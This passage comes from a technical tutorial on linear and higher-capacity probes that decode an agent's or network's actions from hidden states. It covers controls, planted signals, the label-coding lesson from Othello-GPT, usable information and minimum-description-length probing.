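where $\bar h$ is the average over all states. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that the score can't exceed the share of variance in the state's $r$ leading principal components (the directions in which the states vary most), where $r$ is the number of independent dimensions in $z$. For $K$ actions, $r = K - 1$.

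A low reverse score doesn't count against a successful probe. On the open line, where logistic regression recovered the action almost perfectly, the total variance of the two coordinates is 11.5. The action accounts for only 1 of that, so the reverse score is 0.09 against an upper limit of 0.96. Most of the variance comes from the agent's position. We should expect low reverse scores for most agents and world models, since they have to represent much more than one action. A high probe score with a low reverse score supports the claim that the action is linearly decodable, but not that it is a main axis of the representation.

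The trained DINOv3 had a reverse score of 0.18 for the object positions, and the untrained copy had a score of 0.02. On two other image datasets, trained networks had higher probe scores than untrained ones but lower reverse scores. The untrained networks' features varied in only a few directions on those datasets, so there was less unrelated variance to lower their reverse scores. Reverse predictivity is therefore not a general test of whether a network has learned something.

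The random-feature result casts more doubt on probes for some actions than for others. The untrained DINOv3, with 768 features, didn't match the trained network even on object position, which changes fairly smoothly as the picture changes. The best move in Sokoban can change completely when one box shifts by one square, so a random network would probably need to be far wider before a linear probe could decode that move. Fitting the probe to an untrained copy of the agent would test this directly.

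### What the state adds to the input

Researchers often subtract the score of a probe on the observation from the score of a probe on the hidden state. This can hide information that only the state contains. Suppose an agent has two equally common actions. It spends half its steps in corridors, where the observation determines the move, and half at junctions, where the move depends on a cue it saw earlier. Its hidden state encodes the move at junctions and nothing useful in corridors. A probe on the observation and a probe on the state are each right 75% of the time, so the difference is zero, even though only the state encodes the move at junctions.

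Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. If $B$ is the baseline input and $[B; h]$ places it side by side with the hidden state, the conditional score is

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0]),$$

where Perf is the performance on test data and the second probe receives zeros in place of the state. For the agent in the corridors, the first probe is right 100% of the time and the second 75%, so the state adds 25 points. With negative log-loss as the measure of performance, the score estimates how much usable information the state adds to the baseline, which is half a bit here.

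Using conditional probing instead of simple subtraction can change conclusions about layers. In RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word vectors fades, while the rest persists into deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods led to the same conclusions.

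Pimentel and colleagues had proposed a related measure, which compares the information in the full state with that in a reduced version of it, such as the identity of the current word. In theory the full state can't contain less, but their estimates for part-of-speech tags were higher for BERT's states than for plain word vectors in only 5 of 11 languages, and in Turkish BERT's was 0.13 bits lower. They attribute this to limited training data, which made it hard for the probe to recover the word's identity from BERT's state. A conditional probe doesn't have to recover it, because it receives the word vector directly.

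For actions, $B$ can include the previous action and the time step as well as the observation, so that repetition and timing don't raise the state's score. As with the observation baseline, a positive score for a deterministic network without memory means only that the network has made the action easier to decode.

A conditional score of zero from a linear probe is harder to interpret. On the ring, if $B$ is the old position and $h$ the new one, logistic regression gives a conditional score of zero even though the state supplies the whole missing bit. Overfitting can also lower the score, because $[B; h]$ may have thousands more features than $B$ alone. The researcher can allow for this by replacing the zeros in the second probe with the hidden state from a randomly chosen step, so that both probes have the same number of features to overfit.

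## Checking a low score

If a linear probe predicts an agent's next move no better than the majority baseline, many ordinary mistakes could be the cause. Most take little time to find, so the researcher should rule them out before drawing any conclusion about the network. It makes sense to start with tests that need only the stored data, before collecting new recordings or labels.

### Inputs with a known answer

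The quickest test is a positive control, in which the information is certainly present. The researcher appends a one-hot code of the action to each hidden state and refits the probe with every setting unchanged. Accuracy should rise to nearly 100%. If it stays low, the fitting code, the penalty or the scoring is at fault.

Negative controls measure what a particular probe would score by chance. The researcher can replace the states with Gaussian noise or shuffle the labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs. One of its tasks has six possible labels, so a uniform guess would be right 16.7% of the time. Guessing from the position in the sequence alone would be right 17.7% of the time, and the shuffled probes averaged between 17.5% and 17.9%. A real probe that scored 17.7% would therefore have learned nothing useful from the states, even though it beat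 a uniform guess.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* used all of these controls on probes that predict whether a coding agent's run will fail. The probes' average AUROC was only 0.51 when separating failed from successful runs of the same task. A feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.000, while noise and shuffled labels stayed near 0.5. To check the states themselves, the researchers confirmed that the model had loaded correctly by testing its next-token predictions on known text. They also replayed the stored tokens directly because rebuilding the text might have changed the input.

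A control like this can still miss misaligned labels. If the researcher builds the answer code from the label column after matching states to labels, the probe will score 100% even when every label belongs to the previous step. To catch this, the recording program should write the action's code into a spare entry of the state vector as the agent acts. The code then goes through the same matching, splitting and scaling as the rest of the state, so misaligned labels lower the score.

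Random label errors are a less likely cause of a chance-level score. If 10% of the labels for two equally common actions are wrong, a probe that identifies the true action 60% of the time will still match 58% of the labels. The failure-prediction study measured this effect by corrupting known fractions of its labels and refitting the probe. It concluded that mislabelling was too rare to hide an AUROC near 0.60.

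### Reading something else from the same states

The next test is to decode another variable that the states must contain, such as the agent's position or an action given to the network as input. Success shows that the recorded states are meaningful and that the probe can learn from them. In the failure-prediction study, linear probes on the same states predicted the length of the run so far with an $R^2$ of up to 0.98 and identified the code repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. The researchers concluded that the weak scores for predicting failure were not due to an incapable probe.

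That conclusion is a little too strong. Length and repository probably account for much of the variation between states, so even a heavily penalised probe can decode them easily. The repository is also the same in every run of a task, so decoding it doesn't show that the probe can detect differences between those runs. A better control variable would resemble the target. If the target is a move that has four possible values and changes at every step, the researcher might use the previous move or the direction of the nearest wall.

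The researcher can also run the same probe on the vector that feeds the policy's output weights, where a linear decoder certainly exists. If the probe succeeds there but fails at an earlier layer, the procedure works and the low score is specific to that layer.

### Planting a signal

A strong control variable doesn't show how weak a signal the probe could detect. To measure this, the researcher can plant an artificial signal in the real states. For each action $a$, the researcher draws a random vector $u_a$ of length 1 and keeps it fixed. Every state $h$ with the label $a$ then becomes

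$$h' = h + \alpha\, u_a,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal. The researcher does this in the training, validation and test episodes, repeats the scaling and the choice of penalty, refits the probe, and compares its score with those of probes trained on shuffled labels. The strength starts at zero and rises until the probe detects the signal reliably. Several sets of random vectors show how much the result depends on the draw.

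The following constructed example uses the same two actions and Gaussian noise as the earlier one about training-set size, but the shift in the average state is now the planted signal, $+\alpha u$ for one action and $-\alpha u$ for the other. The same kind of probe, with $n$ training steps and $d$ features, has an accuracy of about $\Phi(\alpha^2/\sqrt{\alpha^2 + d/n})$. With 2,000 training steps, this gives:

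| Strength $\alpha$ | Decoder that knows $u$ | Probe, $d = 192$ | Probe, $d = 2{,}048$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 51.2% | 50.4% |
| 0.2 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 51.5% |
| 0.3 | 61.8% | 58.3% | 53.4% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 66.5% | 58.8% |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 83.0% | 75.9% |

With 2,000 independent test steps, a probe that has learned nothing will score above 51.8% about one time in twenty. To beat that threshold at least 80% of the time, a probe needs a true accuracy of about 52.8%. The weakest planted signal in the table that gives this accuracy has a strength of 0.2 with 192 features and 0.3 with 2,048. At a strength of 0.2, the 2,048-feature probe would miss the signal about 60% of the time, although a decoder given the correct direction would be right on 57.9% of steps. A null result from the larger probe therefore doesn't rule out a linear signal of that strength.

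For one of its models, the failure-prediction study reports a minimum detectable within-task AUROC of about 0.554, the lowest score its test could reliably detect. A planted signal instead measures how strong the information in the state must be for the probe to reach that score.

In real hidden states, a few directions often hold most of the variance, so a random vector lies mostly in directions where the states hardly vary. A lightly penalised probe can find it easily because there is little other variation to interfere. But the network may store the action in a direction where the states vary much more. The test is therefore worth repeating with more realistic directions, such as the difference between two randomly chosen states, and with the strength reported relative to the states' standard deviation in that direction.

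Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used a related control but changed the activations while the model was running. Ferrara asked eight language models whether something had altered their activations, and their answers were no better than chance (AUROC about 0.5007). To check that faulty scoring hadn't caused this null result, Ferrara included a model fine-tuned to report such changes, and it correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. To check that the activations contained information about the alteration, Ferrara trained linear probes on the activations of two models. The probes detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, and none of 200 refits on shuffled labels did as well.

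A planted signal calibrates only the probe's sensitivity to linear signals. For example, a researcher could plant one in the ring states that contain both the old and the new position. With a weight of $+1$ on every old-cell entry and $-1$ on every new-cell entry, the original state always scores zero, so only the planted signal affects the score. An unpenalised probe with enough data can find this rule and predict every action from an arbitrarily weak planted signal, but it still can't decode the bit already in the original state. The test also can't detect misaligned labels, because the researcher uses those same labels to plant the signal.

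### Loss curves and penalties

If the probe passes these tests, its training and held-out losses may explain the low score. With four equally common actions, a probe that gives each action equal probability in every state has a log-loss of 2 bits. A training loss near zero with a held-out loss above 2 bits means the probe has memorised its training steps and may need more episodes or a stronger penalty. If both losses stay near 2 bits, the probe has learned almost nothing, either because the fit was too restricted or because the states contain no linear signal it could use.

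A small drop in training loss is expected even if the states contain only noise. With two actions and many more examples ($n$) than features ($d$), an unpenalised logistic regression fitted to noise lowers training loss by about $d/(2n)$ nats per example and raises held-out loss by about the same amount. With 192 features and 20,000 examples, the change is about 0.007 bits in each direction, so a training loss of 0.993 bits would not be evidence of a signal.

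The researcher can draw a learning curve by refitting the probe on growing numbers of episodes and plotting the held-out score. In the constructed example with 2,048 features and a strength of 0.5, accuracy is 54.8% with 500 training steps, 58.8% with 2,000 and 63.7% with 8,000. A curve that is still climbing shows that more data would improve the score. A flat curve is less informative. At a strength of 0.1, accuracy rises only from 50.2% to 50.8% over the same range, and the probe would need about 200,000 steps to reach 52.8%. If scores are this close to chance, the researcher can also check whether probes fitted to separate halves of the data learn similar weights.

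A regularisation sweep refits the probe over a wide range of penalties. If the held-out loss is lowest at an intermediate penalty and clearly below the baseline there, the states contain a usable signal and the original penalty was wrong. If the loss keeps improving as the penalty weakens, the sweep should include smaller penalties. In the earlier example of a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1, reducing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises $R^2$ from 0.17 to 0.99. If the loss instead approaches the baseline from above as the penalty grows, the best available probe makes no use of the states. States without linear information would produce this result, but so could having too few examples.

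### Other layers, positions and times

If the fit looks sound, the next step is to probe elsewhere in the network. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes language models for errors, fits a standardised logistic regression at every layer with each of two ways of aggregating the activations, then selects the combination with the highest mean AUROC.

Choosing the best of many scores makes chance results look better. If none of 200 sites (combinations of layer, position and lag) contained any information about two equally common actions, the best of 200 independent probes would still score about 53% on 2,000 test steps. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but the researcher should still choose the site on validation episodes and report its score on separate test episodes. The failure-prediction study read states at four layers and after four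 different numbers of turns. After correction for multiple tests, one combination was significant for one model, with an AUROC of 0.551, and none was significant for the other.

A signal can also become easier to read deeper in the network. Ferrara's probe made no held-out errors at any of the layers tested after the altered one, although it was only 75.0% accurate in one model at the original site. This may be because later layers combine altered activations from several positions in the text or amplify the difference.

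To check the time lag, the researcher keeps the target $a_t$ fixed and probes $h_{t+k}$ for several values of $k$. If the score peaks one step from the expected place, the labels may be misaligned, or the network may process the information later than the researcher assumed. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied a network trained on Othello games. They found that non-linear probes with a moderate number of hidden units read a square's state best some time after it had changed, and did worse just after the change or much later.

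The action may also depend on information spread over several states. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes two ways to use a whole sequence. If the $S$ states are the rows of a matrix $A$, a linear probe first aggregates them into one vector and computes $\theta^T \mathrm{Agg}(A)$. An attention probe computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(A\theta_q)^T A\theta_v,$$

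where the vector $\theta_q$ sets how much weight each state receives and $\theta_v$ extracts a score from each one.

Averaging the states adds no weights to the probe but can hide a brief signal. If only one of 16 states carries the signal, averaging divides the signal by 16 and independent noise by only 4, so the signal is a quarter as large relative to the noise. Concatenating the states avoids this and keeps the probe linear, but 16 states of 2,048 features give it 32,768 features, so it will need far more data. An attention probe learns only two vectors, but it isn't linear because its attention weights depend on the states. If it succeeds where the linear probe failed, the information was in the window but perhaps not in a form that one affine map could decode.

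### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

A probe can pass all these tests and still fail because the labels don't match the way the network encodes the information. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, the Othello network mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues trained this eight-layer network on 20 million random but legal games, written as lists of moves. Its input never included the board, but it learned to predict a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%.

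Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from its 512-entry hidden states. As *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes, they used 64 separate non-linear probes, one for each square, with the labels black, white and empty. They also trained linear probes with the same labels. The error rates on held-out data were:

| Network | Linear probe, best layer | Non-linear probe, best layer |
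|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe on the main network was wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board appeared to be non-linear.

The linear probe's error rate of 20.4% is only 3.1 percentage points lower than that of a probe that identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of each disc at random, which would be wrong 23.5% of the time. It looks much better when compared with always guessing "empty", which is wrong 47% of the time. If the linear probe did identify every empty square, it was right about the colour of only 57% of the discs. Separate scores for each class would have shown that almost all its success came from telling empty squares from occupied ones.

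Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found the reason for the low score by looking at individual neurons, some of which were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. Since the players alternate, its response depended on whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent. A linear probe that Nanda trained on only the odd moves or only the even ones was nearly perfect, and it worked reasonably well on the other moves once Nanda reversed its output.

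The original linear probe failed because a disc's colour is the exclusive-or of its ownership and the player to move. If the hidden state encodes ownership along a direction $v$, the probe needs weights $+v$ on black's turns and $-v$ on white's. These requirements cancel when the training data includes both kinds of turn, so more data or a better penalty would not have helped.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the comparison on Li and colleagues' network with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". Linear probes with these labels reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer and converged after about 100,000 training samples. With the colour labels, linear probes reached 75.0% and non-linear probes 98.7%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained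 their own Othello network and found nearly the same gap between linear probes, with 99.5% for the new labels and at most 75.8% for the colour labels.

The network also uses the "mine" and "yours" directions. When Nanda and colleagues added these vectors to the activations to change a disc's owner, the network's predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors compared with the legal moves on the edited board, down from 2.72 without the intervention. Their random-network baseline is less convincing because its probe was right at most 37% of the time. Always guessing "empty" would do better than that in Li and colleagues' data, so the probe may not have fitted properly.

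Li and colleagues were right that disc colour was hard to decode linearly, and the new labels don't change that. But it didn't follow that the network represented the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues describe the mistake as "projecting our preconceptions" onto the network.

### Compass directions and turns

Actions can have the same problem. Suppose an agent on a grid faces north, east, south or west and then moves ahead, right, back or left relative to that heading. Its hidden state contains a one-hot code for the heading and another for the relative move, and all 16 combinations are equally common. A linear probe trained on relative labels is always right. If the labels are compass directions instead, each heading and each relative move occurs equally often with all four labels, so logistic regression recovers none of the 2 bits and scores 25%. The reverse happens if the state contains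 the heading and the compass direction while the labels are relative.

A researcher can test for this without knowing how the network encodes actions by fitting a separate probe for each heading. Among steps that start facing north, "left" and "west" are the same move, so either set of labels works. If the separate probes succeed and the pooled probe fails, the labels should probably be relative to the variable that defined the groups. This is the same test as fitting a probe to only the odd or only the even moves in Othello. The main drawback is that each probe gets only a quarter of the steps.

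The agent's output suggests which coding to try first, but that coding may not fit every layer. If the agent chooses between "turn left" and "turn right", its output weights read relative moves from the last hidden state. An earlier layer might still represent a planned route in compass directions.

Continuous actions need similar care. Angles of 359 degrees and 1 degree are close, but a regression on degrees treats them as far apart. Predicting the sine and cosine avoids this. Nanda and colleagues give a related example: gravity depends on the square of distance, so a network might store that instead of the distance itself.

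A researcher who tries many codings and keeps the best needs to score it on new test episodes, as after a search over layers. The conclusion also needs to name the labels that worked. If the probe can decode the relative move but not the compass direction, the network may have both the heading and the relative move, but the researcher has not shown that this layer combines them.

### Symptoms and next tests

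| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The probe can't find an answer code in the state | Faulty fitting code or too strong a penalty | Fit the answer code alone, without a penalty |
| An answer code works if added after matching, but not if written during recording | Misaligned states and labels | Shift the labels one step each way |
| The probe fails even on the policy's final vector | Bad data or a bad fit | Apply the policy's own output weights to the same data |
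| Other variables are decodable but the action isn't | Weak signal, wrong site or unsuitable labels | Plant a signal, then try other layers |
| The probe finds only strong planted signals | Too few examples for the number of features | Add episodes or reduce the number of features |
| Training loss is low and held-out loss is high | Memorisation | Draw a learning curve and try stronger penalties |
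| Held-out loss keeps falling as the penalty weakens | A small-scale feature that the penalty suppresses | Rescale the features and extend the sweep |
| The score peaks at an unexpected time lag | Misaligned labels or later processing | Score only the steps where the action changes |
| Accuracy is well below chance | Dependence between training and test data, or an action encoded in combinations of features | Check the split, then add products of features |
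| Separate probes for each heading or turn succeed, but the pooled probe fails | Unsuitable label coding | Recode the action relative to that variable |
| Losses stay at the baseline for every penalty and site, and the probe finds weak planted signals | No linear signal of detectable size | Try a decoder with greater capacity |

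## Trying decoders of greater capacity

If a linear probe detects weak planted signals but predicts the action no better than the baseline, the hidden state may contain the action in a form that no weighted sum can extract. A decoder that can fit more kinds of rule might extract it. But such a decoder can also memorise more situations, or compute the action from other information in the hidden state, so a gain needs as much checking as the null result did.

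### A ladder of decoders

The researcher adds capacity in steps and keeps the states, labels and split by episode the same throughout. If the target is the action between two successive states, a natural step up from the linear probe is a bilinear decoder, which scores action $a$ with

$$s_a = [h_t; 1]^\top A_a\, [h_{t+1}; 1].$$

Each weight in $A_a$ multiplies one entry of the earlier state by one entry of the later state. Because each state ends with an extra 1, the bilinear decoder can represent any linear probe, so with unlimited data its loss can't be higher than the probe's. But two states of 192 numbers need about 37,000 weights per action, and two states of 2,048 numbers need 4.2 million. Writing $A_a$ as a product of two thin matrices of rank 10 reduces the larger figure to about 41,000.

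Kernel and nearest-neighbour decoders compare a new state with stored training states. A nearest-neighbour decoder predicts the most common action among the few closest training states. A kernel classifier gives every training state a weight and reduces its influence with distance from the new state, for instance as $\exp(-\lVert h - h'\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. The researcher can then try a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 to 50 units, and finally networks with hundreds or thousands of units.

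| Decoder | What it can use | What a gain over simpler decoders suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A weighted sum of the entries | (starting point) |
| Bilinear | Products of entries from two states | The action depends on how the states relate |
| Kernel or nearest neighbour | Similarity to stored states | States with the same action lie close together, but no flat boundary separates them |
| Small neural network | A few learned non-linear features | A fairly compact non-linear rule exists |
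| Large neural network | Many such features | Information is present, but the decoder may do much of the work |

A gain may also mean that the labels were unsuitable, as they were for disc colour in Othello-GPT.

Each decoder needs its own control task, because a decoder with more capacity can also memorise more. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment on grammatical dependence, a bilinear probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A network with one hidden layer was more accurate by 3.3 points on the real labels and by 10.6 on the random ones, so its higher score on the real task is little evidence that it found non-linear structure. For a decoder of state pairs, the control should give each recurring pair of situations a random action. If both states are one-hot codes, a full bilinear decoder has a separate weight for every pair and can memorise any assignment of actions to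 pairs. Its perfect score on the ring shows that the pair determines the action, but not that the decoder learned a rule that would work for pairs missing from the training data.

Every decoder should also get the same tuning budget, both on the real labels and on the control task. For each decoder, the researcher might try the same 20 combinations of penalty, learning rate and training length on both tasks, and choose the best for each task on validation episodes. If the researcher tunes only for the real labels, the control may score badly for lack of tuning and make the decoder look more selective than it is.

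Baselines also need to be tried with greater capacity. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compares a probe for the correctness of a model's final answer with classifiers that use only eleven features of the text. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both sizes of model, and a gradient-boosted classifier (a large set of small decision trees) reached 0.78 and 0.77. Under the study's preset criterion, a lead of at least 0.05, this isn't evidence that the probe used information specific to the hidden states. Logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse than the boosted trees, so a linear baseline would have made the hidden states look more useful.

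Changing one thing at a time also makes decoders easier to compare. In the GPT-2 study described earlier, Li and colleagues used probes to classify phrases by type. Logistic regression scored 71.3% and a neural network 82.1%. With random weights in GPT-2, the scores were 42.7% and 45.2%, so most of the neural network's advantage depended on what GPT-2 had learned. But the logistic regression used only the last layer, while the neural network used a learned mixture of all twelve. The extra 11 points could therefore come from the earlier layers instead of the non-linearity.

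Differences in training can even reverse a result. The reasoning study trained two probes on the same hidden states and used them to compare wrong solutions that had become unrecoverable partway through with wrong solutions that were recoverable. One probe scored the unrecoverable solution higher in 76% of comparisons, and the other did so in 40%. The probes differed in their labels, their weighting of steps, their training schedule and which steps they could attend to, so the study doesn't attribute the reversal to any one of these.

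### Why more capacity can lower the score

A decoder that can represent every linear rule does at least as well as the best linear probe when data is unlimited, but often does worse when data is limited. In the earlier example, where two actions shift the average state slightly amid Gaussian noise, a linear probe with 192 features and 2,000 training steps was 66.5% accurate, close to the best possible 69.1%.

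A nearest-neighbour decoder would be right only slightly more than half the time, because the squared distance between two states barely depends on whether they share an action. It averages 384 if they do and 385 if they don't, with a standard deviation of about 39 across pairs. The linear probe does better because it averages over all the training steps to estimate one direction, while the nearest-neighbour decoder gives all 192 directions equal weight.

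Neural networks can have a similar problem, since they have to learn which features matter as well as how to combine them. One remedy is to add the fitted linear probe's scores to the network's output and start the network's own contribution at zero. Training then begins from the linear solution, and early stopping on validation loss should prevent most of the problem. If the larger decoder still does worse on new episodes, it needs more data or tuning, and its failure doesn't show that the action is encoded linearly.

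### Usable information

Accuracy shows which decoder did better, but it doesn't measure how much information each one extracted. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family of decoders $\mathcal{V}$. Each decoder $f$ in the family turns a hidden state, or an empty input $\varnothing$, into probabilities for the action. The uncertainty that remains for the family is

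$$\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(a \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](a)\right],$$

the lowest average log-loss that its members can approach. $\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(a \mid \varnothing)$ is the same quantity with no state to read. The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to a) = \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(a \mid \varnothing) - \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(a \mid h).$$

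Xu and colleagues require that the family can always ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains linear regressions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information is $R^2$ multiplied by the total variance of the target (up to the choice of units). Log-loss and $R^2$, which researchers already use for discrete and continuous actions, therefore belong to the same framework.

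We can then ask how many bits about the action a linear family can extract, and how many more a larger family can, rather than only whether the action is linearly encoded. On the ring with both positions, the linear family extracts 0 bits and the bilinear family extracts 1. Most real cases should fall between these extremes. If every family can output the overall action frequencies, the first term is the same for all of them, and enlarging the family can never reduce the usable information.

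Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. But ordinary language-processing functions can predict almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decryption makes the information usable to them. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the transformation only makes existing information easier to use. The deeper layers in Alain and Bengio's image networks likewise made existing information easier for linear probes to use.

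The definition assumes perfect fitting to the full distribution, while the researcher has a finite sample and an imperfect optimiser. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from $N$ examples. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the error is at most

$$4\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where every log-probability lies between $-B$ and $B$, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise. The first term is larger for decoders of greater capacity. Even without it, the guarantee is loose. For 20,000 independent examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and $B = 5$ (so no probability falls below 0.7%), the second term alone is 0.17 nats, or 0.25 bits. A weak action signal could be much smaller than that. In practice, the researcher should estimate usable information from the log-loss on new episodes and resample those episodes for an interval.

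The average can also hide where the information is. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version, which for one step is $\log_2 f[h](a) - \log_2 f[\varnothing](a)$. Suppose four actions are equally common and the decoder gives the action taken a probability of only 0.10. The pointwise value is $\log_2(0.10/0.25)$, or about $-1.3$ bits, so the prediction for that step would have been better without the state. Averaging these values separately for each action or kind of situation shows where the decoder benefits from the state.

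### Counting the cost of learning the rule

Usable information describes the best decoder in a family, however much data it takes to find that decoder. Voita and Titov wanted a score that includes this cost. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), they treat probing as a problem of sending labels in as few bits as possible. Alice knows the hidden states and the actions, and Bob knows only the states. They agree on a type of probe and a training procedure. Alice sends the first $t_1$ actions with no help from the states, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible actions. Both then train the same probe on what Bob has received, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all $n$ actions. If the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ denotes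 the probe trained on the first $t_i$ steps, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(a_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

The researcher can compute the length of this online code by training the probe on larger and larger parts of the dataset and adding up its losses on the part that follows each one.

In the following constructed example, an agent has four equally common actions, and the researcher compares a linear probe with a neural network on 1,600 steps:

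| Steps sent | Linear, bits per step | Network, bits per step | Linear, total so far | Network, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 200 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 350 | 460 |
| 201–400 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 610 | 860 |
| 401–800 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1,090 | 1,340 |
| 801–1,600 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2,050 | 1,820 |

Sending the actions without a probe would take 800 bits for the first 400 steps and 3,200 bits for all 1,600. After 400 steps, the network probe's code is longer than 800 bits because the probe initially gave high probability to the wrong actions. After 1,600 steps, its code is shorter than the linear probe's. A researcher would therefore prefer the linear probe with 400 steps of data and the network probe with 1,600, although the hidden states are the same.

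The final losses suggest usable information of at least 0.8 bits for the linear family and 1.4 bits for the network. The network's advantage requires more bits to describe the model, which Voita and Titov suggest measuring as the online code length minus the code length for a probe trained on all the data. If the losses in the last row stand in for those of a fully trained probe, the model takes $2{,}050 - 1{,}920 = 130$ bits for the linear probe and $1{,}820 - 960 = 860$ bits for the network.

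Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer above the word vectors, the probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, while the online code was 96,000 bits long for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones. On the word vectors themselves, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%. The code was still shorter for the real tags, at 173,000 bits against 302,000, because the probe learned them from fewer examples. Across ten probe settings, the code lengths varied less than the accuracies.

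Voita and Titov's other code, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and it gave similar results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) favors online codes, citing earlier work that found variational codes for neural networks were often much longer than necessary. Online codes are also easier to compute, because the probe and its training don't have to change.

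For actions, the blocks should consist of whole episodes in random order, or the probe will predict each block partly from neighbouring steps. The probe's code length should also be compared with that of a code based on the overall action frequencies. For the agent that called a search tool on 2% of its steps, such a code needs only 0.14 bits per step, while a code that treats calling and not calling as equally likely needs 1 bit. Compared with the second code, a probe that learned only the frequencies would seem to compress the labels about sevenfold.

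### Two questions behind the dispute over capacity

Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe because it gives the tightest lower bound on mutual information. But their analysis also shows that if BERT gives every sentence a different set of vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does, regardless of what BERT has learned. This is because someone with unlimited computing power could reconstruct the sentence from the vectors.

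The same reasoning applies to an agent. If no two observations produce the same hidden state, an unlimited decoder can predict the action from the state as well as from the observation, even in an untrained copy of the network. If everything that affects the action also passes through the layer, the agent's remaining layers are already a decoder that reaches the ceiling, because they compute the policy from that state. A large enough neural network trained on enough data should then succeed too, and its success would reveal little about what the earlier layers had computed.

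Hewitt and Liang restrict the probe because an expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in the input. One argument for a linear probe is that a network's next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the state, so it can easily use information that a linear probe can read. But the layer then applies a non-linear function, and later layers can do more, so a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the network can't use the information.

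Both sides are right, because they are asking different questions. To find out whether the state contains any information about the action, a researcher should use whichever decoder has the lowest loss on new episodes, however large it is. Testing whether an earlier layer has already computed the action requires a restricted decoder, because a large one could compute the action itself from a description of the board. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) acknowledges the tension between these aims. It ranks probes by their estimates of mutual information, but it mainly studies how the information is spread across neurons, which those estimates don't measure.

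Pimentel and colleagues call for a more formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Usable information provides one for a chosen family of decoders, and description length provides another for a chosen learning procedure. Neither measure determines which family or procedure is right. Reporting results for several, starting with linear decoders and increasing in capacity, lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

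### A bilinear probe for future chess moves

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applied a bilinear probe to the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the program's usual search through possible lines of play. The structure of the task suggested this kind of probe. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, and it scores a move using only the final vectors of the squares where the piece starts and lands. A bilinear probe can relate one square's vector to another's in a similar way. In Hewitt and Liang's version for words, which the paper cites, the score that links position $i$ to position $j$ is $h_j^\top A h_i$.

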